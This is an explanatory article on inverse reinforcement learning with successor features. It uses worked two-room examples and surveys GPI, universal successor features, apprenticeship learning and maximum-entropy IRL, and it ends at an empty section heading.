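# Learning reward functions and preferences from reward-free data using successor features

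## What does it mean to learn a reward from data without rewards?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a designer specifies the reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer instead tries to infer the reward from a record of an agent's behaviour. Some IRL methods rely on successor features, which are predictions of the features of the world that an agent will encounter if it keeps acting as it does.

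*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car in city traffic to motivate its work. The car's sensors detect what the human drivers around it do, such as braking early for an amber light, changing lanes to get ahead, or turning off towards the motorway. But the car doesn't know where the drivers are going, how skilled they are, or how each weighs speed against comfort, and they aren't trying to teach it. It also has its own destination, so copying another driver's turns could take it to the wrong place. Still, all the drivers respond to the same lanes, lights and obstacles, so what the car learns about these from one driver should help it understand the next.

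### States, actions and values

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a driver, the state might be the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and the actions might be movements of the steering wheel and pedals. The reward is a number that measures how much the driver likes taking a given action in a given state.

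A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent cares about the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at every step forever sums to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it sums to 10, because a higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards.

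Two kinds of value follow. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

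The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The usual task is to compute values from rewards. But given the values, the policy and the transition probabilities, one can also recover the reward by subtracting the second term from the action's value, and several IRL methods do roughly this.

An optimal agent takes the action with the highest value in each state. Apart from ties, that leaves one action per state, so its behaviour is completely regular. People are not like this. The same driver at the same junction goes on amber one day and stops the next, and a strict optimality assumption has no room for the second day. Most of the methods here therefore assume a soft-optimal agent, whose probability of choosing an action grows with the exponential of the action's value:

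$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the agent prefers higher-valued actions. At $\lambda = 1$, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches always choosing an optimal action, and as $\lambda$ grows, the action probabilities become more equal. Only differences between action values affect these probabilities, because a number added to the value of every action in a state cancels from the fraction.

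An agent might behave this way for more than one reason. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the formula from an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Their $V$ and $Q$ include the bonuses that the agent expects in future. Filos and colleagues use the same formula but leave the bonus out, so that $Q$ is the plain discounted reward defined above. Economists have a third account, which Rawat and Rust (2026) present alongside the machine-learning one in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a person always picks the best action, but partly for passing reasons that the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the choices look random to the observer and follow exactly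 the same formula. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the entropy account or the economists' account is true.

### Two kinds of reward-free data

Reward-free data are records of states and actions that don't include rewards. There are two kinds, and the difference between them is important.

Demonstrations come from agents pursuing goals. Filos and colleagues write each demonstration as a sequence $(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_T, a_T; k)$, where $k$ is a label for the driver who produced it. The label lets the learner assume that everything driver $k$ did served the same reward.

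Exploratory transitions come from an agent with no goal, such as a robot arm that receives random motor commands. Each transition is a triple $(s, a, s')$ of a state, the action the agent took, and the state that followed. With enough transitions, one can learn how actions change the state, but not which states or actions anyone prefers.

An observer can in principle learn both the policy and the transitions from demonstrations by counting. Cao and colleagues point out that if a demonstrator visits every state repeatedly, the share of visits to $s$ on which it takes action $a$ converges to $\pi(a|s)$. The share of those visits that lead to $s'$ converges to $P(s'|s,a)$. In practice, demonstrations contain little data about states the demonstrator rarely visits. For example, driving demonstrations rarely show what happens after a car steers into oncoming traffic. Exploratory data, at least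 from a simulator, can fill that gap.

Exploratory data also yield both counts, but the first describes only the random commands. An observer who mistook such a record for a demonstration would get no warning. The soft-optimal formula predicts evenly random choices from an agent that values all its actions equally, so the observer would conclude that the arm has no preference about what happens to it.

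### Copying actions and inferring a reward

If the aim is to act as the demonstrator does, behavioural cloning is more direct than learning a reward. It trains a model on the recorded data to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs no reward and does not assume that the demonstrator is any good. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) counts simplicity and wide use among the method's attractions, and explains that its main weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in training and the states in use. The model's small errors lead it into states that the demonstrator seldom visited, where it has few examples to learn from and so makes larger errors.

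Their example of inferring a reward instead of copying behavior is a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that clones the expert's behavior learns to turn right at a certain junction, but has no guidance at a junction where the expert never drove. A robot that infers a reward may learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and can then look for such roads in districts the demonstrations don't cover.

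The strongest reason to learn the reward itself is to predict behaviour in a changed environment. A policy is a response to particular circumstances, and when those circumstances change, a person with the same tastes acts differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that changing government policy also changes the decision rules used to forecast its effects. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Denmark therefore has no data on how buyers behave when the tax is low, so a model can't learn that behaviour by imitation. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead used car owners' behaviour under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and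 raising the tax on petrol leaves most Danes better off, increases total revenue from cars and reduces emissions.

Another reason to learn the reward is to serve the people observed. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers used a reward model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The system's recommended routes then scored 16 to 24% better on the engineers' measure of route quality.

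All this depends on finding the right reward, or one close enough. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward inferred from city driving may reflect city traffic as well as the driver's preferences. A car that relies on it could drive well in the city but badly in the country, which is the same failure people criticize in cloning.

### The inverse problem and its first difficulty

The IRL problem is to find a reward function for which a given policy is optimal, or soft-optimal. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are known, along with either the policy itself or a finite set of demonstrations from it.

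Control theorists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, asked which criteria would lead to it, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance measures under which a given control law is optimal, already allowing for more than one answer. He gave a complete answer for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with methods for when the observer knows the whole policy and for the more realistic case where only some trajectories are available.

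They called the main obstacle degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The simplest of these is a constant reward, $R(s,a) = c$ for every state and action. Every policy then collects $c$ at every step, so every state and every action has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the one recorded from the driver.

Forbidding constant rewards doesn't help much either. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others makes the observed policy strictly the best. Cao and colleagues mention solutions of this sort. But such a reward only repeats the demonstrations and gives no guidance in new states. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes breaking ties by choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives,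 but this may not be the demonstrator's actual reward.

Assuming that the agent is soft-optimal narrows the set of possible rewards somewhat. Under a constant reward, all action values are equal, so a soft-optimal agent would choose uniformly among its actions. A consistent preference for some actions in the data therefore rules out a constant reward. Noisy behaviour is in this respect more informative than perfect behaviour, because how strongly the agent prefers one action to another indicates how much better that action is. But adding a constant to any reward that fits the data still leaves the policy unchanged, and a much larger family of other rewards also fits.

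### A world with two rooms

A world with two rooms, A and B, and two actions can show most of what goes right and wrong in IRL. *Stay* always keeps the agent in its room, and *move* always takes it to the other one. The discount factor is 0.5. With probability 0.8, the demonstrator picks the action that leads to B, whichever room it is in.

| Room | Action | Next room | Demonstrator's probability |
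|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.2 |
| A | move | B | 0.8 |
| B | stay | B | 0.8 |
| B | move | A | 0.2 |

Part of the record might read: in A, move; in B, stay; in B, stay; in B, move; in A, move. The observer knows the whole table and the discount factor, and assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1. The observer doesn't know the four rewards, one for each row.

Including the entropy bonus in the definition of $Q$ happens to make no difference here. The demonstrator's choices have the same entropy in both rooms, so the bonus raises all four action values by the same amount and cancels.

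At least three different rewards, each at the right size, produce exactly the probabilities in the table. The demonstrator might receive a reward each time it ends a step in room B, or each time it begins a step there, or it might be indifferent to B and receive a penalty for every step that begins in room A.

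## How do successor features separate the environment from the reward?

Two of the rewards that fit the demonstrator in the two-room world depend only on the room where a step begins. One rewards steps that begin in B, and the other penalizes steps that begin in A. To value a policy under either reward, an observer has to know how much time the policy will spend in each room. That time doesn't depend on the reward, so the observer can calculate it once and use it for both.

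### Counting future visits

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation, which gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state under a fixed policy. Dayan wanted to describe states to a learning algorithm so that two states look alike when similar states follow them.

Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix whose entry for $(s,s')$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ goes from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Its square gives the same probabilities for two steps, its cube for three, and so on. The discounted visits then add up to

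$$M = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$$

The identity matrix $I$ counts the visit that the agent is making now. Everything after it equals $\gamma P_\pi M$, so $M = I + \gamma P_\pi M$, which gives

$$M = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

If the reward depends only on the state, we can write it as a list $r$ with one number per state. The policy's value is then $V = r + \gamma P_\pi r + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 r + \dots = Mr$, where $M = I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$. This sum is finite because $\gamma$ is below 1.

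Take the policy that always ends its step in B, by moving when it is in A and staying when it is in B. With $\gamma = 0.5$,

$$P_\pi=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-\gamma P_\pi=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row is $M(A) = (1, 1)$. An agent that starts in A visits it once and then stays in B, where its discounted visits add up to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. The second row is $M(B) = (0, 2)$ because an agent in B never leaves. Both rows sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$ because the agent is always in one of the two rooms.

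A reward of 1 for each step that begins in B is $r = (0, 1)$, and $Mr$ gives A the value 1 and B the value 2. A penalty of 1 for each step that begins in A is $r = (-1, 0)$, and the same $M$ gives A the value $-1$ and B the value 0. Computing the second pair of values took one multiplication and no new experience of the rooms.

A different policy has a different $M$. The demonstrator, who ends up in B with probability 0.8 from either room, has $M(A) = (1.2, 0.8)$ and $M(B) = (0.2, 1.8)$. B is again worth one more than A under both rewards, so both fit the same behaviour.

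### From states to features

A car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so a count of visits to each state would be of little use to it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, count features instead. They suppose that every reward of interest has the form

$$R(s,a) = \Phi(s,a)^\top w.$$

The cumulants $\Phi(s,a)$ are a vector of $d$ features that all the tasks share. The preference vector $w$ holds one weight per feature and differs from task to task. One of the paper's examples is an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. The water and the food stay where they are, and only $w$ changes.

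Putting this reward into the definition of the action value gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\Phi_0^\top w + \gamma \Phi_1^\top w + \dots\big] = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\Phi_0 + \gamma \Phi_1 + \dots\big]^\top w = \Psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w,$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the cumulant vector at step $t$. Because $w$ is the same at every step, it comes out of the expectation. What remains, $\Psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the vector of successor features: the expected discounted sum of future cumulants for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. With one cumulant per state, $w$ is the list $r$ and $\Psi$ is Dayan's count, except that the agent's first action is now free.

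Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, with the cumulants in the place of the reward:

$$\Psi^\pi(s,a) = \Phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\, \Psi^\pi(s',a').$$

Three cumulants are enough for the two-room world. The first is 1 when a step begins in A, the second when it begins in B, and the third when the agent moves. The table gives the successor features of two policies, the one that always ends in B and one that always stays where it is.

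| Room | Action | Cumulants Φ | Ψ, always ending in B | Ψ, always staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | (1, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| A | move | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | stay | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| B | move | (0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1, 1) |

In the last row under the first policy, the agent starts in B and moves, which contributes $(0, 1, 1)$. It is then in A, where it moves again. The entry for that move is $(1, 1, 1)$, which adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ at half weight, so the total is $(0.5, 1.5, 1.5)$.

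### Training Ψ without rewards

Because $\Psi$ obeys a Bellman equation, the usual ways of learning values also learn successor features. The most common is temporal difference learning, which corrects each prediction with the help of the next one. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the learner computes the error

$$\delta = \Phi(s,a) + \gamma \Psi(s',a') - \Psi(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ would take in $s'$, and adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $\Psi(s,a)$. Suppose the fraction is one half, every prediction starts at zero, and the agent stays in B again and again. The second component of $\Psi(B, \text{stay})$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.875, and continues towards its true value of 2.

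This update contains no reward. The recorded agent does not have to follow $\pi$ either, because the learner supplies $a'$ itself. The learner can therefore train the successor features of any policy on exploratory transitions, such as those from a randomly driven robot arm, as long as it has the cumulants and the policy and the data cover the states that policy visits. It finds $w$ separately. Barreto and colleagues use ordinary regression, choosing the weights that best predict the observed rewards from the cumulants. An observer with only demonstrations has no rewards to regress on and has to infer $w$ from the demonstrator's choices.

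The update used to learn successor features is reliable with a table of states, but may not be with a neural network. The usual update treats the target $\Phi + \gamma\Psi(s',a')$ as fixed, even though the target also changes with the network's parameters. Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that these updates generally lack convergence guarantees with non-linear networks and can oscillate or diverge. Their alternative differentiates the squared error through both the target and the prediction. It reached the highest final return of the methods they compared in five test domains.

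When transitions are random, that remedy biases the estimate of $\Psi$, because it minimises a squared error that includes the randomness of the single sampled next state. Averaging the target over $N$ next states drawn from the same state and action cuts this bias to $1/N$. A simulator can supply these samples, but recordings of real driving almost never contain the same situation twice. Their convergence theorem also covers versions that pick tasks at random, but the main version in their experiments learns tasks one after another.

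### Choosing among several policies

Knowing what an old policy is worth under a new reward is useful only if it leads to better behaviour. Barreto and colleagues get there with generalised policy improvement (GPI). The agent keeps a library of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ with their successor features. Given a new $w$, it values every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest value of all:

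$$\pi'(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \Psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it may choose actions using one policy's successor features at the start of a journey and another's later.

The guarantee is that $\pi'$ does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. To see why, write $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ for the highest value that any library policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_{\max}(s)$ for the highest of these over all actions. No library policy is worth more than $V_{\max}(s')$ in the next state $s'$, so for each $\pi_i$

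$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\max}(s')\big] \;\ge\; R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_i}(s')\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a),$$

where the expectation is over $s'$.

Since this holds for every $i$, the left side is at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. The left side is also the total from following $\pi'$ for one step and using $Q_{\max}$ from there on. By the same argument, following $\pi'$ for another step can't lower this total. In the limit, the total includes only the rewards that $\pi'$ collects. If the estimated values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

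The two-room world shows both the strength and the limit of this separation. Suppose a new agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in A and loses 0.5 for each move, so that $w = (1, 0, -0.5)$. The best policy is to go to A and stay there. Starting from B, the agent loses 0.5 by moving, and its later rewards are worth 1, so the value is 0.5.

If the library holds only the policy that always ends in B, its successor features give staying in A a value of 1.25 and moving out of A a value of 0.5, so the agent correctly stays in A. In B, staying has value 0 and moving has value $-0.25$, so the agent stays there too and never reaches A. The value $-0.25$ is correct for going to A and coming straight back, as that policy would. If the library also includes the policy that always stays, moving from B and then following that policy is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the agent goes to A and remains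 there. Neither policy does this alone, and from B the combination earns more than either.

The guarantee therefore compares the new behaviour with the library and doesn't promise the best possible behaviour. Barreto and colleagues also bound the distance from the best. If the library holds optimal policies for tasks $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then the loss on a new task $w$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

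where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a cumulant vector. An agent that has solved a similar task before should do well on the new one. The bound is a loose one, though. In the example with one policy it allows a loss of about 8.5, when the gap between the best and worst conceivable totals is only 3 and the actual loss is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the multiplier in front is 40. Filos and colleagues derive a worst-case bound of this kind for successor features that come from demonstrations.

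Barreto and colleagues tested GPI on a simulated floor of four rooms with three classes of objects and a goal. Every 20,000 steps they started a new task by drawing new rewards for the objects, some positive and some negative, for 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies directly, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In a second experiment, they trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and its performance on the other 8 also improved. These agents observed their rewards or received a description of the task, so the experiments tested how well they reused knowledge, not whether they could infer goals.

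### Taking the task as an input

A library has to store a separate $\Psi$ for each policy, and learning one of them helps with another only through GPI. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replace the library with a single network $\Psi(s,a,z)$. The extra input $z$ is a task vector, and it stands for the policy that is optimal for the reward $\Phi^\top z$. The value of that policy on a task $w$ is

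$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \Psi(s,a,z)^\top w.$$

The vector $z$ determines how the agent behaves and $w$ scores that behaviour, and the two can differ. To train the network on one transition, the learner samples several values of $z$, finds the action each policy would take next, and applies the temporal difference update for each $z$. This lets it learn about policies that no agent has followed in the environment.

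When a new task $w'$ arrives, the agent can put $z = w'$ into the network and rely on it to generalise. It can also run GPI over the training tasks, or over any other set of vectors. Borsa and colleagues use a traveller's day out to show when the choice matters. The traveller can go straight to the best coffee shop or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to explore and then choose among seven places, five of which offer some of both. If the agent has learned one policy for a traveller who wants only coffee and another for one who wants only food, neither policy would use the mixed places after exploring. GPI over the two therefore never explores, even for a traveller who wants both. The agent stuck in room B has the same problem. With a network trained on randomly sampled $z$, and GPI over five random vectors, the agent came close to the best possible result.

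Their larger experiment gave a different ranking. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and trained on four tasks that each rewarded one kind of object. On new mixtures, including ones with objects to avoid, GPI over the four training policies did better than setting $z = w'$. Adding the $z = w'$ policy to the training policies sometimes made GPI worse, probably because GPI takes a maximum, so a single overestimated value can lead to a bad action. When they sampled $z$ more widely in training, setting $z = w'$ did almost as well as GPI over the training policies. Taking the task as an input removes the search for a suitable policy, but the network then has to be accurate for tasks it never trained on.

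### What still depends on what

In $Q = \Psi^\top w$, only the vector $w$ depends on the reward once the policy is fixed. $\Psi$ depends on the cumulants, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the policy, so it is not a model of the environment alone. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert et al., 2017) points out that the current policy and the transitions together determine the order in which future states appear. An agent with a model of the transitions could plan for any reward, but $\Psi$ contains only the consequences of following one policy. The reward can also affect $\Psi$ through the choice of policy. A new $w$ usually has a new optimal policy, whose successor features may not have been learned, as with the agent stuck in B.

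A change in the transitions makes $\Psi$ itself wrong. Suppose the door between the rooms starts to stick, so that a move out of A succeeds only half the time. For the policy that always tries to end in B, $M(A)$ changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$. If the reward is 1 for each step that begins in B, the old successor features still give A a value of 1, but its correct value is now $\tfrac23$.

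Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address this problem by giving the transitions weights as well. They write $P(s'|s,a) = \varphi(s,a,s')^\top p$, where $\varphi$ is a second set of features and $p$ describes the physics of one environment, such as how slippery a floor is. The value becomes $p^\top \tau(s,a)\, w$, where $\tau$ is a matrix the agent learns under reference physics $q$. If $p$ differs from $q$, the formula is exact only for the first transition. In the sticking door example, it accounts for the sticking on the first attempt but treats the door as working after that. This puts the value of A at 0.75, much closer to two thirds than the earlier figure of 1. Their version of the GPI bound has extra terms for the mismatch, which vanish when all the physics are the same.

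The test used a grid of three rows and four columns, where the agent may slip sideways and receives a penalty for every step. After training on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty, the method chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average over a range of new combinations, compared with 86.7% for a universal successor features approximator with the same training. The agents received the features and, during testing, the true weights for the reward and the physics, so the result shows how well $\tau$ generalises when the changes are already known.

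### What the linear form assumes

For a single reward, the assumption that $R = \Phi^\top w$ restricts nothing, because one can take $\Phi = R$ and $w = 1$, which makes $\Psi$ the ordinary action value. Barreto and colleagues say this, and *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) repeats it before raising the question of where the cumulants should come from. With a few more rewards the assumption still restricts nothing, because each reward can have its own cumulant. It becomes a real restriction once there are more tasks than cumulants, since all the rewards must then be linear combinations of the same $d$ cumulants.

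The two-room world has four combinations of room and action, so four suitable cumulants could express any reward. The three in the table look reasonable, but they can't express one of the rewards that fit the demonstrator, which pays 1 whenever a step ends in B. That reward makes moving good in A and bad in B, but the features allow only one weight on moving for both rooms. If the four combinations count equally, the best approximation is a constant reward of 0.5, which makes every policy optimal and so loses all information about what the agent prefers.

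*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) includes this kind of loss in an error bound for GPI with successor features. The bound has one term for the distance from the new task to the nearest known one, one for the part of the reward that the cumulants can't express, and one for errors in $\Psi$. More policies reduce the first term and better training reduces the third, but neither reduces the second. The paper also compares methods in a small environment with 104 states, where every term can be computed. Their total errors were similar but came from different sources.

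In some settings, the agent is given the features. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, as described in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026), a designer names the objectives in advance, such as a robot's speed and energy use, and a user weights them. The reward is then linear by construction. In other settings, the agent has to learn its cumulants, usually from the reward. In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues fitted cumulants to the rewards of the first 20 tasks, and the agent that used them reached good performance sooner than one with the exact features. They suggest that the learned features were active over more of the floor and so gave a denser signal to learn from.

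In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) train cumulants to predict rewards and safety costs and to reconstruct the state and action, then freeze them. When the dangerous places on a map change, the agent only has to refit the cost weights, which took a few interactions in their navigation tests. But refitting wouldn't be enough for a cost that the frozen features can't express.

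Learning cumulants without reward is harder because the Bellman equation for $\Psi$ doesn't determine $\Phi$. If both are learned from this equation alone, setting both to zero everywhere satisfies it. Nikulski and colleagues mention this problem, called representation collapse, and avoid it by supplying the features. Learning $\Phi$ first with another objective also avoids it, but Di Ventura and colleagues object that this doesn't ensure that the features are suitable for predicting $\Psi$. They describe a 2026 method, TD-JEPA, that trains the features and the predictor together with one temporal difference loss. Forward-backward representations predict future states directly, so they don't need a separate choice of $\Phi$.

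Successor features can also be extended to rewards that are not linear in the cumulants. Shrirao and colleagues build on a formulation by Reinke and Alameda-Pineda that predicts how often each possible value of the cumulant vector will occur, instead of predicting the discounted sum. The value of an action is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that cumulant vector, and the reward can be any function of the cumulants. In the two-room world, the cumulant vector takes four different values, one for each combination of room and action, so this version can express the reward for ending in B. However, it needs a separate prediction for every value the cumulant vector can take. With 20 yes-or-no features, that means about a million predictions, compared with 20 for ordinary successor features.

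## Can an expert be imitated without knowing its reward?

Successor features can be used to compute a policy's value from a preference vector $w$, but an observer who has only demonstrations doesn't know $w$. The observer doesn't need $w$ to do as well as the demonstrator.

### Matching the expert's totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) began with how hard it is to write down a reward for highway driving. A driver weighs speed, distance to other cars, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could state the weights. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and had an expert demonstrate the driving. They call this apprenticeship learning.

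For a policy $\pi$, let $\mu(\pi)$ be its successor features $\Psi^\pi(s,a)$ averaged over starting states and the policy's first action. These are the expected discounted totals of the features over a whole run, and the policy's expected return is $w^\top\mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's totals $\mu_E$. Then for every $w$ of length at most 1,

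$$\big|w^\top\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^\top\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first step holds because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. If the learner's feature totals equal the expert's, their returns are equal too, whatever the weights. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, but a learner that matches a mediocre expert will also be mediocre. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the learner's possible loss grows in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

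To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary one. It picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. A person can then choose a policy from the list, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's.

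In a driving simulator, one of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of all five. Its weights mostly made sense, with collisions weighted negatively for the careful driver and positively for the reckless one. But Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, because the guarantee depends only on the feature totals.

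### Choosing among the policies that match

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room world starts in A, and the only features are visits to A and visits to B. Its totals are $(1.2, 0.8)$. An agent that always moves out of A and stays in B half the time has the same totals. So does an agent that chooses at random once, at the start, and either moves to B for good, with probability 0.8, or never leaves A. All three earn the same under any reward for being in a room. But their discounted numbers of moves are 1.12, 1.6 and 0.8, in that order, so their rewards differ if the true reward also penalizes moving, which the features leave out.

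Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this ambiguity by choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, the one with the highest entropy. It shows no preference between paths beyond what the match requires. When transitions are deterministic, it has the form

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top f_{\text{path}}\big),$$

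where $f_{\text{path}}$ is the feature total along the path and $\theta$ is a vector of reward weights. The learner fits $\theta$ by making the demonstrations as likely as possible. The gradient is the expert's totals minus the learner's, so the weight on a feature rises while the learner collects too little of it, and the fitting stops when the totals match.

The 2008 method needs an approximation when transitions are random. Later work mostly uses maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this the most popular formulation of IRL. In the two-room world, maximum causal entropy selects the demonstrator's own policy. If the reward depends only on the room where a step begins, heading for B is worth the same from either room, so a soft-optimal agent heads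 for B with the same probability in both. Only a probability of 0.8 gives the right totals.

Ziebart and colleagues' comparison with an earlier model also shows the effect of the entropy bonus in $Q$. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, one through the first exit and two through the second. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Without the bonus, a driver who follows the formula for soft-optimal actions takes each exit half the time, so the lone route gets a probability of one half. The bonus adds $\log 2$ to the value of the second exit, which makes it twice as likely as the first.

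They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance. The average was 77.7% for the best competing IRL model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The gain over other IRL methods was small, but the model also gives the probability of any route, which can help predict a destination from the first part of a trip.

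### A game against an opponent

Both methods alternate between changing the reward and finding a policy for it. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) treats apprenticeship learning as a game. An opponent chooses, from a class of rewards, the one under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert, and the learner improves its policy under that reward. If the learner matches the expert even under the worst reward, it does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

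Later methods replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon also introduced in 2016, the network learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner earns reward by making them hard to distinguish. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) equivalently describes the problem as making the learner's discounted visits to every state and action resemble the expert's.

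Training is difficult because the reward changes whenever the learner does. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the alternating updates may fail to converge, collapse onto a narrow range of behaviour, or settle on a poor solution. Solving a reinforcement learning problem for each new reward also takes a lot of computation.

### Successor Feature Matching

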